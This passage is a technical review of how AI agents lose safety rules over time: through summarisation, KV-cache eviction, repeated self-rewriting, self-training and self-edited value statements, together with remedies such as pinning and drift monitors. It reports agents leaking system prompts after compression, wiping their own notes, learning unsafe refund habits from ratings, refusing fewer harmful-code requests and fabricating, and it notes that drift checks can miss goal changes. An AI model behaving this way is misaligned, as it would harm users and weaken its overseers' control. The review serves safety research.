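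The exact survival rates are uncertain. The researchers used an automatic classifier to decide which lines were safety rules, so the percentages leave out any rules it missed. The paper is also inconsistent about the first round. Its main results for four language models range from 45% to 53%, while its discussion of limitations gives a range of 19% to 42%. The sharp fall over five rounds is clear in either case. (The next section covers agents that repeatedly rewrite their long-term notes.)

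### Losing rules from the KV cache

An agent can also lose access to a rule without any change to the text. As a language model reads, it stores two vectors for each token at every layer. The key determines how strongly later tokens draw on that token, and the value contains the information they take from it. Together these make up the key-value cache, or KV cache, which saves the model from processing the whole text again for every new word. When the model is about to produce a word, it forms a query vector q and calculates

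output = Σ wᵢvᵢ, where the weights wᵢ = softmax(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value for token i, and d is the length of the key vectors. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, so tokens whose keys match the query contribute most.

The KV cache grows with every token and can take up a lot of memory in a long conversation. KV-cache compression often works by evicting entries, which means deleting the keys and values of some tokens. StreamingLLM, for example, keeps the entries for the first few tokens and the most recent ones and evicts the rest. Other methods estimate which tokens matter from how much attention they have received. If a method evicts most of a rule's tokens, the rule still appears in the transcript, but the model can hardly use it.

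Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested five eviction methods on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. As the methods evicted more of the cache, the models stopped following some kinds of instruction much sooner than others. In the main case study, the system prompt contained a rule against revealing its contents, followed by an instruction about how to answer. The models mostly kept following the instruction even after heavy compression, but they soon began to reveal the system prompt when asked, because most methods had evicted more of the rule than of the instruction.

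When the researchers put the rule after the instruction, the models followed the instruction less well, so neither order protected both. At the highest levels of compression, the models revealed less again, but only because they had lost the text they would have revealed. A tester who measured only leaks might think that the heaviest compression had restored the rule.

One remedy is to evict the same share of each part of the prompt. If a rule takes up 100 tokens, an instruction takes up 300 and the cache has room for 200 entries, this keeps 50 entries for the rule and 150 for the instruction. Another remedy is to protect the rule's most important words from eviction. Chen and colleagues scored each remedy by averaging the gain in instruction-following and the reduction in leaks, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With StreamingLLM, both remedies scored between 0.17 and 0.22. With another method,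 H2O, equal eviction scored only 0.006 for Llama, which is less than the measurement uncertainty.

Both remedies require someone to mark which tokens belong to the rule. The experiments also compressed fixed system prompts in advance, so they provide only indirect evidence about rules that a user adds during a conversation.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

Asking the summariser to preserve rules helps, but not enough. OpenCode's prompt included an instruction to keep lasting constraints, and Zerhoudi and colleagues instructed the summariser to keep every safety rule, yet the summaries in both studies omitted many of them. When Wang and colleagues wrote a prompt specifically about constraints, fewer than 40% of the constraints in chat conversations survived.

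In a more reliable method, called pinning, the software stores each rule separately and adds it back word for word after every compaction. In Chen's tests, pinning reduced violations to zero in all seven models. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token context. The rule still worked when Chen pinned 15 irrelevant rules beside it.

Pinning did not make the agents too cautious. In 84 tests of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague or making a purchase below the spending limit, agents with a pinned rule completed 99%, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule in their full context but not pinned. Chen thinks that stating the rule explicitly helps the agent to distinguish permitted actions from forbidden ones.

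The software can pin a rule only if it can identify and quote the rule. A user who corrects an agent's draft emails several times may expect the agent to learn a preference that no single sentence states, and pinning would not preserve that preference.

Wang and colleagues built a system in which a small language model reads each user message as it arrives and copies any constraints into a register, which the software attaches to every summary. The register kept 90% to 95% of the constraints. Processing 100,000 tokens took at most about 13 seconds, and far less when most of the text came from the agent, because the system reads only user messages.

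To check whether agents followed the constraints, the researchers gave them questions with two options, only one of which complied. An agent could comply by luck, so they corrected for this:

effective retention = (C − C₀) / (C₁ − C₀)

C is the share of compliant answers with the method being tested, C₀ is the share when nobody has stated the constraint, and C₁ is the share when the constraint appears right after the summary. A score of 0 means that stating the constraint made no difference, and 1 means that nothing was lost. About 54% of answers complied with ordinary summaries, compared with 93% to 96% with the register. Effective retention with the register was at least 0.957 in all three kinds of conversation.

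The system reads only user messages, so it would miss a rule in a policy document that the agent opened with a tool. The basic procedure also adds constraints without removing old ones. If a user first told an agent to ask before sending emails and later allowed it to send them freely, the register could contain both instructions. A working version would need a way to remove outdated rules, and errors in that step could remove a rule that still applied.

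### Labelling text by type

Zerhoudi and colleagues propose labelling everything in an agent's instructions and notes by type, then compressing each type differently. This is a form of importance-weighted distortion in which any change to a safety rule carries an infinite penalty. The table shows how their method treats the five types and what percentage of each remained after they halved the text. For comparison, it gives the results of keeping only the first half.

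| Type | Example | Treatment | Kept with labels | Kept by cutting off the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rule | Never prescribe a drug the patient can't take | Word for word | 100 | 50 |
| Procedure | The command to run before merging code | Word for word | 100 | 82 |
| Fact | The kind of interface a server offers | Shortened | 50 | 75 |
| Preference | Use two-space indentation | Shortened | 51 | 63 |
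| Past event | Yesterday's change to a module | Reduced to a placeholder | 84 | 77 |

The method protects rules and procedures at the expense of facts and preferences. This can be dangerous when a fact implies a rule. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" contains no command, but an agent that loses it might prescribe amoxicillin, which is a type of penicillin. When the researchers wrote safety rules as plain statements of this kind, GPT-5.4-mini recognised only 62% of them as rules, compared with all of them when they were written as commands.

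Their solution was to ask how much more dangerous the agent's actions could become if it lost the line:

margin(i) = max over actions a of [P(unsafe | a, without i) − P(unsafe | a, with i)]

A language model estimates this margin for each line i, and any line that scores above 0.5 counts as a safety rule. The allergy line scores highly because losing it makes a prescription for amoxicillin much more likely to cause harm. This method raised recognition of rules written as plain statements to 90%, though it recognised slightly fewer of the rules in other forms. The software scores each line only once, which takes about 0.9 seconds.

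The 100% in the table means that the method kept every rule the classifier found, but the figure doesn't account for any rules the classifier missed. The automatic scoring was also lenient. Two people checked a sample and found that 28% of the passages the software had counted as preserved had become weaker, usually because a qualification was missing. Under their stricter standard, the labelled method's score fell by 5 percentage points and the scores of three simpler methods fell by 15 to 30.

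Zerhoudi and colleagues report that their method kept 96% of the rules after five rounds. The method doesn't shorten rules or procedures, so keeping that many is hard to reconcile with halving the text five times. Its output may have been longer than Sonnet's by then, which would make the comparison with Sonnet's 10% unfair.

Tests of behaviour gave more modest results. In 200 medical scenarios, agents made the right decision 97.0% of the time with labelled compression and 92.5% of the time with Sonnet's summaries, but agents that received only the beginning of the policy did just as well, at 98.0%. Labelled compression had a clearer advantage in simulated airline customer service, where agents completed 26.5% of tasks with it and 15.4% with only the beginning of the policy. They completed 34.2% with the full policy, although the difference between that and labelled compression could be due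 to chance.

No method can keep every rule word for word if the rules don't fit. Zerhoudi and colleagues define the smallest safe budget as the combined length of all rules and procedures. Below that size, their software is supposed to report the result as unsafe. For the few instruction sets made up largely of rules and procedures, it did so in 28% of cases. With this check switched off, those sets appeared to keep all their rules but had lost 57% of them on average. If the budget is too small and can't be increased, the agent would have to move some of its instructions to outside storage and retrieve them when they apply.

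## How losses build up when an agent revises itself many times

A rule that is very likely to survive one rewrite can be unlikely to survive fifty. Suppose an agent regularly rewrites its notes, and each rewrite keeps a particular rule with probability 0.98. If the rewrites are independent and nothing restores a lost rule, the rule survives n rewrites with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is about 0.82 after ten rewrites and 0.36 after fifty. For the rule to have a 90% chance of surviving all fifty, each rewrite would have to keep it with a probability of about 0.998.

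Losses build up because the agent makes each version from the one before. Suppose each rewrite has a 2% chance of dropping a rule. If the agent copied the rule from a fixed original every time, a mistake in one version would not carry over to the next, and the fiftieth version would contain the rule with probability 0.98, just like the first. Even unreliable repair limits the loss. If a missing rule has a 20% chance of returning at each rewrite, perhaps because a user notices and repeats it, the probability that the rule is present settles at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.02), or about 0.91.

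### Where the calculation breaks down

Losses slow over time when some rules are easier to keep than others, because the fragile rules tend to disappear first. Suppose half of an agent's rules always survive a rewrite and the other half each survive with probability 0.96. On average, 98% of the rules remain after one rewrite and 56% after fifty. If every rule had the same 98% chance of surviving each rewrite, an average of 36% would remain after fifty. The losses in Zerhoudi and colleagues' repeated summaries slowed in a similar way.

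An agent can also lose many rules at once. Suppose each rewrite has a 2% chance of wiping the notes and otherwise keeps everything. Each rule still has a 36% chance of surviving fifty rewrites, but an agent with ten rules will end up with all of them or none. If the rules disappeared independently, the chance of keeping all ten would be about 1 in 24,000. Sudden losses are harder to predict, because a tester who checks the first five versions has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong.

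The probability of loss may also change as the agent keeps revising itself. Notes that have grown too long need heavier cutting. An agent that has lost a rule may break it, get a good result and record the shortcut as a success, which makes the rule less likely to return. In Tětek and colleagues' worst case, the possible loss grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### Context collapse

Zhang, Hu and colleagues recorded a sudden loss of this kind in *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025). They tested a method called Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent uses simulated apps such as email. At each step, a language model rewrote all of the agent's notes. The notes grew until step 60, and the next rewrite cut them to less than a hundredth of their length.

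| Agent's notes | Tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.7 |
| At step 60 | 18,282 | 66.7 |
| At the next step | 122 | 57.1 |

"Agentic Context Engineering" describes an agent that built up its context over sixty steps, then erased it in a single rewrite, leaving a 122-token summary that nobody had asked for. The paper calls this context collapse.

Missing content can't fully explain the result, because the agent did worse with the short notes than with none. Perhaps the remaining text was so general that it misled the agent. The difference could also be partly luck. The scores match 107, 112 and 96 tasks out of 168, the size of AppWorld's normal test set, so the agent may have completed only 11 fewer tasks with the short notes than with none. This single case study doesn't show how often such collapses happen.

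The same researchers describe a slower problem, brevity bias, in which repeated optimisation produces short, generic instructions. In earlier work on prompts for writing software tests, the process kept producing nearly the same sentence, "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". Every rewrite keeps an instruction like this because it applies to almost any project, but a warning about one particular tool gets lost.

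Their remedy, ACE, stores the notes as separate items. Each item has an identifier, a short piece of content, such as a strategy or a common mistake, and two counters for how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. An update works like this:

1. The agent attempts a task and marks which items helped or misled it.
2. A second component, the Reflector, studies the attempt and draws lessons from it.
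3. A third, the Curator, turns the lessons into a few new or corrected items.
4. Ordinary software, with no language model involved, merges these into the notes.

Items that the update doesn't mention stay unchanged, so the agent no longer risks losing its whole memory at every step. On average, ACE scored 10.6% higher than the comparison methods on agent tasks and 8.6% higher on financial tasks. It also cut the time needed to update the notes by 86.9% on average.

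Itemised notes still need pruning when they outgrow the context. ACE removes duplicates by comparing items' embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. This comparison might treat "Refund orders under $50 without approval" and "Never refund orders over $50 without approval" as duplicates because their wording is similar, and the agent would then lose one of the rules. The tests of ACE measured task success, so they provide little evidence about whether rules of conduct survive.

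### Harm from what the agent stored

Perfect copying would not help an agent that has recorded a bad lesson. In one experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a simulated customer-service agent dealt with users for 100 rounds and could look up records of its earlier work. The researchers tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed.

The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The researchers concluded that it had learned to associate refunds with high ratings. The memory system saved records of past attempts and retrieved the relevant ones, so the agent had an accurate record of a wrong decision that earned a reward, rather than a bad summary that left out a rule about refunds.

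This result comes from one scenario with ten queries per test, so each changed answer moves the score by ten points. To confirm the explanation, the researchers would have to delete the refund from the agent's memory and see whether its earlier behaviour returned.

A more controlled test used 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The researchers wrote a history of actions and feedback for each case, then gave the agent a new query. Without the histories, none of the seven models gave an unsafe answer. With them, leading models such as GPT-5 and Claude-4-Sonnet gave unsafe answers in more than 60% of cases. In one medical case, Gemini-2.5-Pro only reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

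*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 11 newer models. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe answers across the models. In the last column, the agents also received a cautionary instruction.

| Scenario | No memory | Memory | Memory and caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48 | 81 | 54 |
| Customer service | 1 | 89 | 80 |
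| Medicine | 0 | 64 | 55 |
| Finance | 1 | 32 | 24 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any condition, and the other ten models all gave more with memory than without it. The sales cases are weaker evidence, since the models gave unsafe answers to nearly half of them even without memory. With the cautionary instruction, GPT-5.2 gave no unsafe answers in sales, but all its answers in customer service were still unsafe. The researchers designed these cases to expose the problem, so the percentages don't show how often an agent would pick up such lessons in ordinary work.

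### Separating the two causes

Compression and content could both have contributed to another result in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B distilled strategies from three rounds of software-repair tasks. With these strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases, the agent neither refused nor produced working harmful code, so the drop in refusals overstates the increase in danger.

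The strategies may have left out cautions in the original records. They may also have preserved a habit of finishing every task, which is useful in software repair but dangerous when someone asks for malware. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the agent with no records, with its complete records and with the distilled strategies. If it refused 99% of harmful requests without records, 60% with complete ones and 54% with strategies, most of the drop would have come from the content of the records rather than from distilling them. Researchers would also need to test irrelevant notes of the same length, because a longer context might itself weaken refusals.

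An agent can repair a loss from compression by going back to the original text, but a bad lesson learned from feedback needs a different remedy. Itemised updates would have preserved the customer-service agent's lesson about refunds, and the lesson's "helpful" counter would have risen with every good rating. To remove such a lesson, someone has to judge it by a standard other than the feedback that produced it. The researchers tried a weaker remedy, telling the coding agent to treat its memories merely as references, and its refusal rate recovered to only 66.9%.

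### Repeated changes to the weights

New training can overwrite what earlier training stored in a model's weights. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, examined this in SEAL, a system in which the model writes its own training data. This is closer to self-modification than most of the experiments on compressed weights. SEAL learns the facts in a passage as follows:

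1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of its implications, which the researchers call a self-edit.
2. Software fine-tunes the model on the passage and the self-edit, using a small set of added weights.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. Further training reinforces the self-edits that led to the best answers, so the model learns to write better ones.

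The original model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on self-edits raised this to 39.7% before the model had practised writing them and to 47.0% afterwards.

The researchers tested how repeated updates affect older knowledge by updating the model on one passage after another and retesting it on all the earlier ones each time. Its performance on earlier passages declined gradually but never collapsed completely. SEAL rewards a self-edit only for its effect on the current passage, so training does not reward self-edits for protecting what the model already knows. The researchers suggest adding a penalty for getting worse at earlier tasks.

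When the model instead learned 200 passages in a single training run, it answered 43.8% of the questions, not far below the result for one passage at a time. Like copying a rule from a fixed original, this avoids a chain of versions. However, the agent has to store all 200 passages until the training run, and it may not have room.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) finds that when a model is trained on a new task, the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, measured on that task, predicts how much it forgets. Shenfeld and colleagues trained models with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, then tested the models' earlier abilities. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting at the same level of performance on the new task. It trains a model on its own answers, which favours solutions close to what the model already does, while supervised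 examples can move it much further from its original behaviour.

An agent could therefore use KL divergence from its first version as an early warning of forgetting, without retesting every old skill. It would still need tests to find out what it had forgotten.

Refusals can also weaken gradually during self-training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* describes another experiment, in which two 7-billion-parameter models spent 200 training steps setting themselves coding problems and learning from their attempts. Their safety, tested every ten steps, trended steadily downward, unlike the customer-service agent's sudden collapse. The problems contained nothing explicitly harmful, which fits Ji and colleagues' finding that even harmless training can weaken late-learned habits. But at least one of the models was a base model without the usual alignment training, so its decline is poor evidence about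 how such training wears off.

After a model had trained itself in this way, the researchers gave it extra safety training to try to repair it. Its share of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still lower than before self-training.

### Training on a model's own output

A model that learns only from its predecessor's output can lose rare knowledge by chance. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 examples, one of which shows a rare emergency procedure. It then writes 1,000 examples for its successor, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing the procedure. The chance that none of them shows it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a successor that never sees the procedure can't pass it on. If every later model generates examples in the same way, based on the frequencies in its own data, the procedure has about an 84% chance of disappearing within ten rounds. A procedure that appears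 in half the examples would almost certainly survive all ten.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied this process, which they call model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each successor on text generated by its predecessor. The models lost the rare parts of the original distribution first, and their output deteriorated over later generations. The deterioration was much smaller when each generation also trained on a tenth of the original data.

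In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) object that this assumes developers throw away old data each time they generate more. They compared replacing the data with adding to it. In a simple case, linear regression, the error that builds up over n rounds is proportional to the following quantities:

replacing the data: n

keeping all the data: at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

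After fifty rounds, the first is 50 and the second is about 1.63. The second always stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the whole. In experiments with language models, keeping the old data also prevented collapse.

An agent with limited memory could keep a small set of original examples unchanged for its most important rules and procedures. Original data limits how much rare material the agent loses by chance, but it protects less against changes that the agent's rewards consistently favour, such as a growing readiness to give refunds.

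### Agents that edit their own values

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, let agents revise written statements of their values. Each agent used Claude Opus 5 to improve a program over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes, and kept only its saved files between sessions. It started every session by reading an instruction file containing one of four short statements based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. "Openness" favoured bold changes, for example, while "conservation" favoured proven approaches. One control group received unrelated text of similar length, and another received a sentence saying that the agent had no values.

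In the main experiments, the software restored the statement before each session, so the agent always worked from the original. Across six tasks, agents did better with openness values than with no values, and worse with conservation values. On one task, a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon, the researchers also let the agent edit its statement and keep the changes for later sessions. The table gives the average final scores from ten runs of each kind.

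| Starting statement | Fixed | Editable |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Unrelated text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap between the highest and lowest groups shrank from about 60,000 points to about 20,000. Chance could account for some of this, because groups with extreme averages in one set of runs tend to be less extreme in the next. Openness fell and conservation rose, with p-values of 0.009 and 0.045, but neither change meets the threshold of about 0.008 that a strict correction for six comparisons would require.

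Similar scores don't prove that the agents had come to value the same things. In a preliminary reading of the edited statements, the researchers found that most had become highly specific to the task, and that the statements tended to grow to several times their original length. The agents were adding text, so this was drift without compression. The statements described a style of working, and the agents could not edit the separate safety rules.

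These agents changed their values when they had permission, contrary to Omohundro's prediction that an agent will protect its values. A few lines in an instruction file evidently don't work like a utility function. The edits also didn't reliably improve performance, since the openness group lost much of its advantage. The agents didn't know that other statements existed, so an agent in that group couldn't tell that its original statement was unusually effective.

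Editing core instructions does not always make an agent less safe. Liu and colleagues ran OpenClaw agents for 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Each agent had a "SOUL" file containing its main behavioural instructions, which it could change in response to what it read. Some models edited the file, while less capable ones only read the posts. The researchers then tested agents with and without one of the edited files on 30 web pages containing hidden or deceptive instructions. They concluded that the interactions may not have reduced safety, although 48 hours is too short to rule out a slower decline.

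### Checking drift against the first version

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose checks that halt repeated revision if a model drifts too far. In their experiments, Qwen3-8B answered a task, received feedback and tried again for up to 20 cycles. The software compared each new answer with the initial model's answer and combined four differences into a Goal Drift Index:

GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

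The meaning component is (1 − s) / 2, where s is the cosine similarity between the two answers' embeddings. The distribution component measures how far a collection of recent answers has moved from the original collection. Structure covers features such as length and lists, and vocabulary covers word frequencies. The process stops if the index exceeds 0.44 or an answer satisfies none of its stated constraints. It also stops if the model seems likely to lose earlier gains, or if quality has levelled off.

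The researchers used 63 tasks each in coding, mathematics and truthfulness. Quality scores rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in coding and from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics, but only from 0.678 to 0.704 in truthfulness. The average index was between 0.32 and 0.36 in all three areas. The model broke no constraints in coding or mathematics but committed 170 violations in the truthfulness tasks, more than half of which involved fabrication.

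Sahoo and colleagues think drift would have been much greater without the safeguards, but the experiment doesn't establish that because they did not run the same tasks without them. The revision also worked through prompts and left the model's weights unchanged, so the results may not apply to an agent that retrains or compresses itself.

The index measures changes in answers, which can be poor evidence of changes in goals. Suppose an agent's answer changes from "I will ask before deleting the files" to "I will delete the files without asking". If the embeddings have a similarity of 0.9, the meaning component is 0.05 and adds only 0.019 to the index. Even a similarity of zero would add only 0.19. A change of layout could add up to 0.21, even if it made no difference to what the agent does.

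The threshold of 0.44 rests on little data. The paper gives the number of calibration tasks as six in one place and 18 in another, with three cycles per task, while the main experiment allowed 20. It also gives two figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer, 27.5% and 91.5%. The count of 173 out of 189 matches the higher figure. The paper reports 3,780 cycles in total, which is 20 for every task, even though tasks were supposed to stop once they had settled.

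The separate check on constraints could catch the agent that no longer asked before deleting files, but only if someone had written a rule about deletion. Sahoo and colleagues also acknowledge that the checks may miss a fault present from the start. If the initial model already deleted files without asking, a later version that did the same would show no drift.
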